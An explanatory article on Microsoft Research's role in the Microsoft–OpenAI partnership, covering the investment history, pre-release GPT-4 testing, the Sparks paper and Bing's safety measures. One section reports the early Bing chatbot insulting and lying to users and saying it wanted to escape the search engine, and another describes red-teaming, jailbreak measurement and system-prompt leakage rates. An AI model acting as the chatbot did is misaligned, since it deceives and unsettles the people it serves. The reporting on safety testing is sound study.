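# Microsoft Research and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

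## Why Microsoft invested in OpenAI when it had its own research lab

Microsoft Research is Microsoft's in-house research organisation. Rick Rashid, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University, founded it in 1991 and ran it for 22 years. GeekWire put its staff at more than 1,100 in a 2024 history of AI at the company, while The Information put it at 1,500. Its scientists work on speech recognition, computer vision, machine learning and many other subjects, and they publish much of what they find. Peter Lee, who led the organisation until March 2026, defended open publication in The Korea Daily's *Peter Lee, Microsoft’s ‘secret weapon’ and AI pioneer, emphasizes Small Language Models*, arguing that it lets more people use AI.

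OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its backers, among them Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, committed at least $1 billion, according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI's stated aim is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise outside capital, with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and has added more than $12 billion since.

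The investment puzzled some observers, including the machine-learning researcher Benjamin Recht, who pointed out in Fortune (2019) that Microsoft already had one of the world's most respected private research institutions. People inside the company wondered too. Eric Horvitz, a longtime leader of the lab and now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, told GeekWire that any acquisition or partnership, including this one, raises the question "why not us?"

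### The lab before OpenAI

Microsoft Research had worked on neural networks, the layered models behind today's AI, for years before OpenAI existed. When Lee arrived in 2010 to run the Redmond laboratory, colleagues were trying them on speech recognition with Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, two academic pioneers of the method. Lee thought the project was ridiculous, but within months the error rates had fallen dramatically. In October 2012, Rashid spoke to an audience in Tianjin while a Microsoft Research system turned his English into Mandarin in his own voice. Satya Nadella saw a neural speech translator soon after he became chief executive in 2014 and quickly approved it for Skype.

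Skype seems to have been an exception. Three employees told The Information that Microsoft was very slow to commercialise its AI research, and Nadella repeatedly complained to colleagues about the pace. The lab does not control alone how quickly its research becomes products, so this complaint doesn't show how good the research was.

Until early 2020, Harry Shum led both Microsoft Research and Microsoft's AI and Research Group, an engineering division that had grown to 8,000 people within a year of its creation. Horvitz was director of Microsoft Research Labs before his promotion that year, and Lee was running Microsoft Healthcare. GeekWire reported Lee's appointment as head of Microsoft Research in 2020, though a later GeekWire item dates it to September 2022. Either way, he did not yet head the lab when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI.

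### The emails of 2017 and 2018

Much of the public evidence about Microsoft's reasoning comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Microsoft is also a defendant. GeekWire, whose reporters reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautioned that the exhibits are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims. His lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft knew of a problem with the nonprofit and gained control anyway. A scientific assessment of OpenAI by Microsoft Research would have done little to support that argument, so its absence from the exhibits is weak evidence that nobody wrote one.

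The relationship started as a cloud-computing sale. OpenAI had been running its experiments on Amazon's cloud, and in 2016 Microsoft persuaded it to switch to Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, by offering $60 million of computing for $10 million. An internal slide deck from that August listed prestige and the hope of attracting developers and start-ups to Azure as reasons for the deal. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over three years. According to an email in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, OpenAI was on course to use up all the discounted computing in half that time.

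In August 2017, after an OpenAI program won at the video game Dota 2, Altman asked Microsoft for far more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, to tackle the five-a-side version of the game. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, estimated that the deal would cost the company about $150 million and called it a non-starter. Altman then proposed a smaller deal, a gaming partnership with Xbox in which OpenAI would share its technology. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not pay for it.

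Nadella raised the matter again in January 2018, writing that OpenAI was pushing AI at a level that none of Microsoft's own teams could match. But he could not tell what the research was or how it might help Microsoft, which was renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing in return. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, replied that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that train neural networks.

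The two men responsible for research were also unenthusiastic. Shum had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI", as quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). He agreed with Scott that another discount made no financial sense. Horvitz objected to the direction of the work. He had called Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, and suggested that the two organisations collaborate on AI that extends human intellect rather than AI that beats people at games. Brockman was friendly, but Horvitz sensed little interest. Horvitz suspected that the Dota project served Musk's wish to show why everyone should worry about AI.

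Of the ideas in these exchanges, Horvitz's came closest to giving Microsoft's scientists a role. Nothing came of it, and the rest of the discussion was about money and rivals. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon, criticize Azure as it left, and then produce a major innovation for a competitor. Microsoft still declined to pay, and OpenAI took its Dota work to Google.

Shum had reason to be sceptical. No AGI breakthrough was close in 2018, and a program that plays Dota had no obvious use for a company selling office software. But he and his colleagues had not taken into account that the systems OpenAI was building to train game-playing programs could also train other kinds of models.

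### What changed by June 2019

By then, companies could invest in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Scott testified in May 2026 that he learned of the capped-profit structure over dinner with Altman in late 2018. He also learned that Altman was about to run OpenAI full time, and that Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member who had donated to the nonprofit, was putting money into the new company. That eased a concern Scott had raised in March 2018 that OpenAI's donors might not know of its commercial plans.

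The larger change was in Scott's view of Microsoft itself. On 12 June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, and Nadella forwarded the message to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this". The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), first became public through the US antitrust case against Google, so Musk's lawyers did not select it. Scott admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the game-playing systems of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain as stunts. The same infrastructure had since produced language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

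Scott's example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft had the template for the larger version, BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Training it still took Microsoft about six months because the company's infrastructure was not up to the job. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft began, so by Scott's count it had a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. He saw the effect in Google Search, where a measure of question-answering that Microsoft tracked had just jumped by 10 percentage points.

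Scott wrote that Microsoft had very smart machine-learning staff in its Bing, vision and speech teams, but that the core deep-learning group within each team was very small and had constrained ambitions. Even with new resources, he added, these groups would need time to learn to work at scale. He judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

Scott describes a company without the machines to train a large model quickly and with few people who had ever done it. A company can be in that position even if its research lab publishes excellent papers, and the visible text of his email does not support reading it as a verdict on Microsoft Research. He never names the lab. Bing is a product group. The vision and speech teams are harder to place, because Shum's responsibilities had covered both engineers and researchers, and Scott does not say which he meant. Redactions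 also cover two of the email's four pages entirely and parts of the others.

The lab did have a shortcoming of its own, though, and the best evidence of it comes from Horvitz. He attended one of the first meetings between the two companies' technical leaders, where Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sketched on a whiteboard how OpenAI would build AGI. Horvitz told GeekWire that OpenAI struck him as a different kind of company, perhaps unrealistic and less scientifically based. Microsoft's researchers had plenty of wild ideas themselves, he said, but in machine learning they "hadn't fully grokked yet the power of the scale". They had not thought hard about the possibility that much the same methods would be enough with more data and computation. He was speaking in 2024, after ChatGPT had succeeded, but his admission deserves some weight because it reflects badly on his own organisation.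 Better hardware alone would not have solved the problem, because somebody also had to want to use it to scale up existing methods.

In the same month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. In their memo they described Microsoft as "scrambling to replicate" what Google had done with its own training systems. Scott wrote in an appendix that, without OpenAI, "gaps in experience and talent" would make an in-house programme slow and risky. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands were extreme enough to reveal what Microsoft needed to build. Google had such customers in its own laboratories, while Microsoft had none if Nadella was right in January 2018.

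Gates disagreed with the investment, by Nadella's account. Nadella said in a deposition that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". He also recalled, in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Gates telling him that he would "burn this billion dollars" on what was then a nonprofit. The remark about burning money was a prediction that OpenAI would fail, which turned out to be wrong. The argument for building in-house was about where Microsoft's capability should sit, so it would hold even if OpenAI succeeded. Nadella's later testimony that the company had taken on "a massive dependency" gives that argument some support.

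According to the deposition, Nadella and Scott drove the decision. They had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers (the type of neural network used in the GPT models) and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. GeekWire's accounts of the 2019 documents do not mention any advice from Microsoft Research, though a company might be expected to consult its research lab on a judgement about research.

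### What the money bought

Microsoft made three large investments in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, each with its own set of contracts. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gives a detailed but heavily redacted account of the terms. Court documents fill some of the gaps.

| Date | Sum | What Microsoft obtained |
|---|---|---|
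| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option on a second billion | Exclusive supply of cloud computing; a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and sole responsibility for commercialising the partnership's results; approval rights over major corporate decisions; a right to appoint a director to the nonprofit, which it never used |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion, undisclosed until January 2023 | Revised contracts, which kept the right to a director but let OpenAI do some commercialising of its own |
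| January 2023 | $10 billion | An agreement of about eight years; exclusive cloud supply for research, products and developer access; a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property that only OpenAI itself shared, with AGI carved out; a share of revenue; no right to a director |

The approval rights covered changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had an effective veto. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had never rejected a request. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

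Hood doubted that the profit cap would be much of a restraint, since it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, and she expected the real money to come from Azure. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, explains that the developer in such a deal commits to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The investor therefore provides part of the investment as computing and gets some of the cash back as sales. The arrangement also gave Microsoft the frontier workload that Scott wanted. Within six months of the first deal, the two companies had built a supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, and in 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to that model. By January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was projecting for the board a return of $92 billion on a cumulative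 $13 billion, according to GeekWire's report of Nadella's testimony. Nadella added that the return could as easily have been zero.

### Where Microsoft Research stood in the deals

The published terms give Microsoft Research no role, although the CMA describes the partnership as an agreement to collaborate on "AI supercomputing and research". OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue, and the collaboration arrangements are meant to help Microsoft build the results into its software. The partnership also involves regular contact between senior decision-makers and joint work on supercomputers. The CMA removed confidential text from its sentence on how the collaboration operates, so the full terms could include a clause about the lab. The FTC found that partnerships of this type give the cloud company access to the developer's intellectual property and may let the partners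 place engineers inside each other's firms. But its staff pooled and anonymised evidence from three partnerships and did not report whether Microsoft's researchers had any such access.

Microsoft Research did influence how much Microsoft spent on the partnership's computers. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, which Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research and Mark Sellke of Harvard presented in 2021, argued on theoretical grounds that models need many more parameters than people had supposed. GeekWire reported that the paper helped persuade Nadella and other leaders to spend billions more on AI infrastructure, which then served both OpenAI and Microsoft. Lee called it a "major, major moment". But as the lab's president he had an interest in saying so, and Microsoft had already bet on scale once by 2021, so the paper probably strengthened a conviction that Nadella and Scott already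 held.

The Korea Daily credits Lee with leading "the internal technical review of OpenAI", but gives no date or details. Scott testified that Microsoft had to complete technical, financial and legal checks before the 2019 investment. Lee may have run the technical checks, in which case he did so while at Microsoft Healthcare. The phrase fits at least as well with late 2022, when he briefed Nadella on tests that Microsoft's researchers had run on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

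## What Microsoft Research found when it tested GPT-4 before release

### How the researchers got in

In August 2022 Altman and Brockman demonstrated what would become GPT-4 over dinner at Gates's house. Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, recalled the evening in Axios' *Microsoft executive VP bets big on AI*. He, Gates, Nadella and another executive, Rajesh Jha, took turns trying to stump the model. It passed the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, as Gates had challenged it to do. The group was most impressed by its answer when Gates asked it to play a doctor explaining a diagnosis to the parents of a sick child.

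Lee and Horvitz sat together at Brockman's demonstration, which also used AP biology questions. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2023), Lee recalled that the model explained its choices with the word "because", laying out causes and effects that let it rule out the other options. He thought a language model should not be able to do this, and asked Horvitz where the analysis was coming from, but Horvitz had no idea. Lee had arrived as a sceptic, a little worried that Microsoft was investing so much in the technology, according to This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*.

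That autumn a limited number of people at Microsoft received access, and each signed a non-disclosure agreement. They could discuss the model with nobody else, so a small group met every Friday in a conference room to compare experiences. In *First Contact*, the opening chapter of his book on GPT-4 and medicine, Lee wrote that he used the system daily for more than six months before its release, under an "assignment from both companies" to find out how it might affect health care. OpenAI therefore had some say in what the head of Microsoft's research lab studied.

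Horvitz got access to the model through Aether, an internal Microsoft committee on responsible AI that he chaired. He wrote in Microsoft's *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (2023) that Aether's leadership and engineering teams had early access to investigate the risks. With OpenAI's support, he later arranged confidential access for 20 outside experts, who wrote essays about the model's possible benefits. The published accounts do not explain how work was divided between Aether and the lab. The lab's researchers also helped integrate GPT-4 into Microsoft's products, including the new Bing search engine.

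The researchers tested a text-only version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still changing. Lee noticed that it invented facts less often as the months passed, so the same question asked in October and February may have gone to different versions of the model. The researchers could question it freely, but they did not know exactly what data OpenAI had used to train it, as Bubeck acknowledged in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). OpenAI has never published the model's size either.

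### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Fourteen of the researchers published their findings in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They used a 1994 definition of intelligence as a general mental capability that covers reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. They defined AGI as a system with broad abilities of this kind "at or above human-level", as quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023).

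Researchers usually measure a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Bubeck gave several reasons for using other methods. The existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4, and they suited tasks with one right answer better than tasks such as writing a film review. Exams written for people also leave out abilities that any person is assumed to have. GPT-4 outscored every human user on a website's mock interview for software engineers at Amazon, but such interviews don't test whether a candidate can remember one day's work the next day.

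Bubeck's main worry was contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Google had put an identifying code into its benchmark suite BIG-bench so that developers could tell whether a model had been trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had been trained on all of BIG-bench. The code shows only that some text containing it was in the training data, but that is enough to make any BIG-bench score for GPT-4 hard to trust.

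The researchers invented tasks that they thought nobody had put online. In one, they asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT suggested balancing the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book, putting the laptop on top of them, and then adding the bottle and the nail.

Bubeck thought of the best known of these tasks in the middle of the night. He asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical documents. The model could produce only text, so it wrote drawing commands, which Bubeck ran through a separate program. The picture was crude, with an oval body, rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from somewhere. To test this, the researchers deleted the horn from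 the code and turned the animal to face the other way. When they gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4, told it that this was a unicorn without a horn, and asked it to add one, it put the horn on the head.

The second step is much better evidence than the first. Bubeck was "pretty sure" there was no TikZ unicorn online, but he could not search the training data. The altered code put the head in a different place, so a memorised drawing would not have helped much. GPT-4 had to work out from the shapes and their coordinates which one was the head and where its top was. This shows that it could relate a description in words to positions on a page. Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 "really understands" what a unicorn is, which is a much stronger claim.

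The researchers sometimes broke their rule about new tasks. In Lee's favourite experiment, Mark moves a cat while John is out. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would look for the cat where he had left it, and added that the box and the basket "think nothing since they are not sentient". The puzzle is a version of a well-known psychological test, so similar questions were very likely in the training data. Another early task was to write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A blog review, *Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the proof itself must appear many times in the data, so GPT-4 only had to find the rhymes.

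### Coding, mathematics and planning

The paper did include conventional tests for coding and mathematics. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of research on ChatGPT and GPT-4, summarises the results. GPT-4 matched human accuracy on problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, while ChatGPT reached about half the human average. In mathematics, GPT-4 did much better than Minerva, a Google model specialised in the subject, while ChatGPT did worse than Minerva on average.

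Longer proofs were harder to grade. In one that the paper counts as correct, GPT-4 considered a function g and numbers x and y with g(x) > x² and g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy. It asserted that g(y) must then be less than y², without explaining why. A reader of the blog review called the step nonsense. Others supplied the missing reason. Since (x − y)² is never negative, x² + y² ≥ 2xy, so if g(y) were y² or more, g(x) + g(y) would exceed 2xy, a contradiction. The first reader accepted this and changed his verdict from "incorrect" to "incomplete". It was still unclear whether GPT-4 had skipped an easy step or had not known how to do it.

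GPT-4 had surprising trouble with simple arithmetic. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. If it has to give the value of 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 at once, it can't write down the two products first. When told to write out every intermediate step, it can produce 13,224 and 27,946 and then add them to get 41,170. Bubeck and colleagues found that with this instruction, accuracy rose to 100% for numbers between 1 and 40 and to 90% for numbers up to 200.

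Writing out the steps did not prevent every error. Bubeck's favourite example was a sum in which GPT-4 had to choose a single digit to change so that the total would change in a particular way. A person would try digits until one worked, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random and gave it as the correct answer. The wrong answer then became part of the text it used to choose its next words, and it made more mistakes in justifying the first one. It also failed to write a poem whose last line reversed the words of its first, because that requires knowing the ending before writing the beginning.

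The researchers attributed these failures to an inability to plan ahead. The blog review gave a narrower explanation, that GPT-4 could not carry out any step it did not write down. This explanation fits the arithmetic results well but the digit puzzle less well, since GPT-4 could have written out its trials.

### The medical tests

A second paper from the same month, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), used ordinary exam questions and dealt with contamination differently. The researchers tested the model on practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise there, and bought the questions from one of the bodies that run the exam. Four of the five authors, including Horvitz, gave their affiliation simply as Microsoft, and the fifth worked at OpenAI. Most of their results are for the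 version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released to the public.

The researchers used plain prompts, with either no worked examples or five chosen at random, and did not ask the model to reason step by step. The pass mark is about 60%.

| Practice material | Questions | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-3.5, five examples | GPT-3.5, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessment | 2,173 | 86.65% | 83.76% | 53.61% | 49.10% |
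| Sample Exam | 376 | 86.70% | 84.31% | 58.78% | 56.91% |

The paper's introduction presents the highest scores as GPT-4's results without examples, but the detailed tables show that they come from the five-example tests. The error is small and does not affect the comparison with the pass mark. About one question in seven referred to an image that the model could not see, and GPT-4 still got roughly 70% to 80% of these right. In one, about a man with heartburn, the history was enough to make the diagnosis without the photograph. GPT-4 beat Google's Flan-PaLM 540B on the other medical benchmarks except PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers.

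Nori and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy. When it assigned its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, the answer was right 93% of the time. At the same confidence, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

The researchers checked for memorised questions by trying to make GPT-4 reproduce them and measuring how closely the output matched the originals. On SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test, 17% of its attempts matched the original question almost exactly, with 99% overlap. No attempt on the licensing questions reached even 50% overlap. A match is strong evidence that a question was in the training data, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a model may have learned from a question that it cannot recite. However, the licensing questions were also behind a paywall, which together with the low overlap makes large-scale contamination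 unlikely.

The partnership gave Microsoft's researchers access to GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. An outside laboratory could not have obtained this version, which typically scored 3 to 5 points higher than the public one. The result complicated OpenAI's earlier report that the training did not reduce exam performance. The researchers published this finding with an OpenAI employee as a co-author.

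The tests were multiple choice and left out the interactive cases in the licensing exam's final step, so they don't show that GPT-4 could treat patients. Lee discussed its practical use in *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, written with Zak Kohane of Harvard Medical School and others, and in an article for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, both published in spring 2023. He expected GPT-4 to be widely used in medicine and thought it could soon take over paperwork such as requests for insurance approval. He also warned that it fabricated information and made elementary statistical errors, which it sometimes attributed to the user. He recommended having a person check the output and also giving it to a second session of GPT-4, which found mistakes more readily than the first.

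### The critics and their answers

Only the *Sparks* paper caused a public dispute. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called it an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches" in a New York Times report, which Khaleej Times reprinted as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed the paper in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

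Outsiders could not repeat the experiments, because OpenAI had not yet trained the early version to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and it never released that version. Microsoft replied that the public model was less powerful, which may be true but makes the claims harder to check. The medical results suggest that the gap between versions was modest on exams, but they don't cover drawing or planning. Anyone could try the same prompts on the public GPT-4, but even this approximate check has been difficult since OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service in October 2026.

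Sap also objected to the method. The researchers had already conceded much of this in their introduction, where they acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet rigorous scientific standards. Impressive answers show that a model can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. The defence of the method is that only invented tasks were free of contamination, and that the researchers looked for failures and reported them at length. That is a good reason to invent tasks, but it does not explain why the researchers could not write a hundred new stacking problems and count the correct answers.

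Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, called the paper's central claim "silly" because it was open to interpretation. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) quote him asking whether a calculator could also count as an early and incomplete AGI. The comparison is unfair because the paper's definition of AGI centers on breadth, and GPT-4 could handle law, medicine and programming. But the definition also includes planning and learning from experience. The paper documented failures of planning, and Bubeck said that GPT-4 forgot everything between sessions and could not easily learn new concepts. GPT-4 was not an AGI by the paper's own definition, so the claim depends on the word "incomplete", and the paper does not specify how much a system can lack and still qualify.

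The researchers also worked for OpenAI's largest investor, and their paper praised OpenAI's product in the month of its launch. Bubeck and Lee said that they had been unsure how to describe the system's behaviour and chose the title to capture other researchers' imagination, which does little to answer Sap's criticism. Several of the team had started as sceptics, including the mathematician Ronen Eldan, who had thought language models were bluffing until he spent days discussing mathematics with this one. His change of mind makes it hard to believe that the excitement was only marketing. The claim also didn't entirely suit Microsoft, since its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. But sincere people can still be too easily impressed by a model that few others may examine, and the non-disclosure agreements kept sceptical colleagues elsewhere from arguing with them for half a year.

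The experience also led Microsoft to reorganise parts of the lab. By May 2023 it had created several groups for this line of research, including one under Bubeck, who joined OpenAI the following year. Lee believed language models were following the same path as 3D computer graphics, which one of Microsoft Research's first three groups worked on in 1991. Industry took over graphics so completely that the lab no longer works on it.

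### Comparing OpenAI with its rivals

In September 2024 Microsoft Research published an evaluation with almost the opposite design. *Eureka* (Balachandran, Chen et al., 2024) compared 12 models from six families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one of its nine authors, Hamid Palangi, had worked on *Sparks*. The team returned to benchmarks, but generally chose ones on which at least about half of the models scored below 80%, so that the scores could still show differences between models. They also released their code and experiment logs.

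Balachandran and colleagues found no single best model. OpenAI's GPT-4o led in detecting objects in images and in spatial reasoning, and it was the only model that consistently did better with a picture and text together than with text alone. It trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in geometric reasoning. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4 1106 Preview, was one of the two models with the highest rates of toxic text. When the researchers ran identical prompts three times with the randomness setting at zero, several GPT-4 versions still gave noticeably different answers. In the GPT, Claude and Llama families, a newer model sometimes failed on more than 10% of the examples that its predecessor had got right.

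Such results can help customers choose between suppliers, and some were unflattering to Microsoft's partner, OpenAI. The tests required no special access because the developers had already released the models.

The next study, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), returned to the weakness that the arithmetic tests had exposed in 2023. By then, developers had begun to train "reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1, to write out long working before they answer. The researchers compared five of these with four conventional models on eight kinds of problem. They asked every question five times and recorded the average, best and worst results, along with the amount of text each model generated. In some trials, they also gave a model feedback on a wrong answer and let it try again.

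The team dealt with contamination by generating many of the problems with a program. One test asked the model to find the shortest route through a set of points, and another asked it to find true-or-false values that satisfied a list of conditions. The researchers could make new problems at any time, set their difficulty and compute the exact answers. This kept the problems novel, as Bubeck's group had wanted, and added the quantitative measurement its critics had found lacking.

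Training models to write out their working helped on all eight kinds of problem, but the benefit shrank as problems got harder, and longer working did not reliably produce better answers. On a 2025 mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 used at least five times as much text as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for nearly the same accuracy. OpenAI's o1 offered the best balance of accuracy and length on at least five of the eight benchmarks, but R1 beat it on Omni-MATH, a larger and more varied set of mathematics problems. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, choosing the best of five answers from GPT-4o, a conventional model, would have come within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average. That assumes a perfect judge, which is available only on tests with known answers.

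Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both GPQA's hardest subset and the 2025 mathematics competition as legacy tests. In 2023, Bubeck identified proving new theorems as the clear frontier GPT-4 had not crossed, though he thought it plausible that a later system would.

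## Putting OpenAI models into Bing and checking their safety

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI did not announce the model until March.

Work on the product had started at about the same time as the research. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the safety measures, the company began exploratory tests of GPT-4 in late summer 2022. These included red-teaming with OpenAI, in which testers deliberately tried to make the model behave badly. The testers used the model without added safeguards to learn what it would do on its own. Their findings helped OpenAI develop the model further and Microsoft plan Bing's defences.

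### What Microsoft added to GPT-4

When a user asked Bing for, say, anniversary trips within a three-hour flight of London, Bing first ran one or more web searches. It then sent GPT-4 the user's request, the recent conversation, text from the top search results and standing instructions that Microsoft called the metaprompt. The metaprompt included an instruction to base the answer on the search results. GPT-4 wrote a reply, and Bing added links to the websites it had drawn on.

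Other AI models, called classifiers, checked the user's text and the reply for harmful content. When a classifier flagged something, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results.

These measures reduced errors but did not eliminate them, because a model can fail to follow its instructions or misread a source. Microsoft acknowledged that Bing's answers sometimes contained claims that were not in the search results. Its early tests suggested that this happened more often with calculations, company earnings, and exact dates and prices.

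Microsoft credits its Office of Responsible AI, its engineering teams, Microsoft Research and Aether with helping to develop these safeguards, but does not explain who did what. Ashley Llorens said on the Microsoft Research podcast that he and Lee were among the lab's contributors. In *Keynote*, a talk at the first Microsoft Research Forum, Lee said Microsoft had devoted some of its best expertise, "specifically Microsoft Research", to understanding the risks of the first GPT-4 products and building the guardrails.

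When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, academics began to study its safety in public. The lab's scientists already knew a stronger model well, but secrecy meant they had to stay silent during this debate, and Lee said that other researchers noticed.

### What went wrong after the launch

Within days of the launch, users found that the chatbot could insult them, lie, sulk and claim to identify its enemies. In a long conversation with New York Times reporter Kevin Roose, it wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him, according to Fortune (2023). Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot.

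Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns, as reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Microsoft explained that very long chats could make the replies repetitive or lead them away from the intended tone. This is plausible because each new request to GPT-4 included the recent conversation, so one strange reply could influence the next. But the limit made the chatbot less useful, and Microsoft took months to restore longer conversations.

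OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers, according to Techyes's summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal story. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, defended the early release, saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark as an example of companies testing AI on the public.

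Mehdi had a point, because no team of testers can anticipate millions of conversations. But Microsoft had already tested a chatbot on the public in India. On 23 November 2022 a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that it had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". It is unclear whether anyone responsible for Bing read the complaint before February.

### How Microsoft measured harm automatically

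Red-teaming can show that a chatbot is capable of harmful replies, but not how often they occur. To measure how often, Microsoft needed to grade large numbers of conversations, and people are too slow to do this every time a product changes. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses GPT-4 for most of the work. The system closely resembles the one Microsoft says it used for Bing.

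The process has four steps:

1. Experts on a particular harm write a template for a conversation that might bring it out, with blanks for details such as the topic or a group of people.
2. A program fills in the blanks. One AI model then plays the user and holds the conversation with the chatbot under test.
3. Another model grades the conversation against written guidelines, which define the harm, give examples and specify what counts as a failure, or "defect". For violent content, the experts might set up a severity scale from 1 to 10 and count anything from 7 upwards as a defect.
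4. The program divides the number of defects by the number of conversations to get the defect rate.

While experts develop the guidelines for a new harm, people grade a sample of the same material so the team can compare their scores with the model's. After that, the system can run without the human graders.

Magooda and colleagues reported one such comparison, in which people and GPT-4 each graded 266 answers from 1 to 5 on how well the source text supported them. The two scores were identical for 60% of the answers and within one point of each other for 80.5%. If both had scored at random, with each score equally likely, those figures would have been about 20% and 52%. GPT-4 was therefore probably doing better than guessing, although chance agreement would be higher if most of the answers deserved the same score. The researchers had not yet measured how often two people agree, so it is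 hard to judge whether 60% is good.

They also compared three unnamed chatbot models. The models produced violent content at nearly the same rate, between 17.1% and 17.7%. One reproduced protected song lyrics in 45.8% of the tests, compared with 17.9% for each of the others. It also revealed its hidden instructions in 79.4% of attempts, while the others did so in just over half. Differences this large can help a company choose between models. The absolute rates mean much less, because they depend on which conversations the experts chose to simulate. A defect rate of zero would show only that the chatbot had passed those tests.

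The method can miss harms that nobody wrote a template for. Microsoft's new measures for Bing covered harmful content, unsupported claims and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A declaration of love to a married reporter does not clearly fit any of these categories. The simulated user may also behave differently from a real one. Magooda and colleagues warned that it could misrepresent how some groups speak, which would hide harms to those groups.

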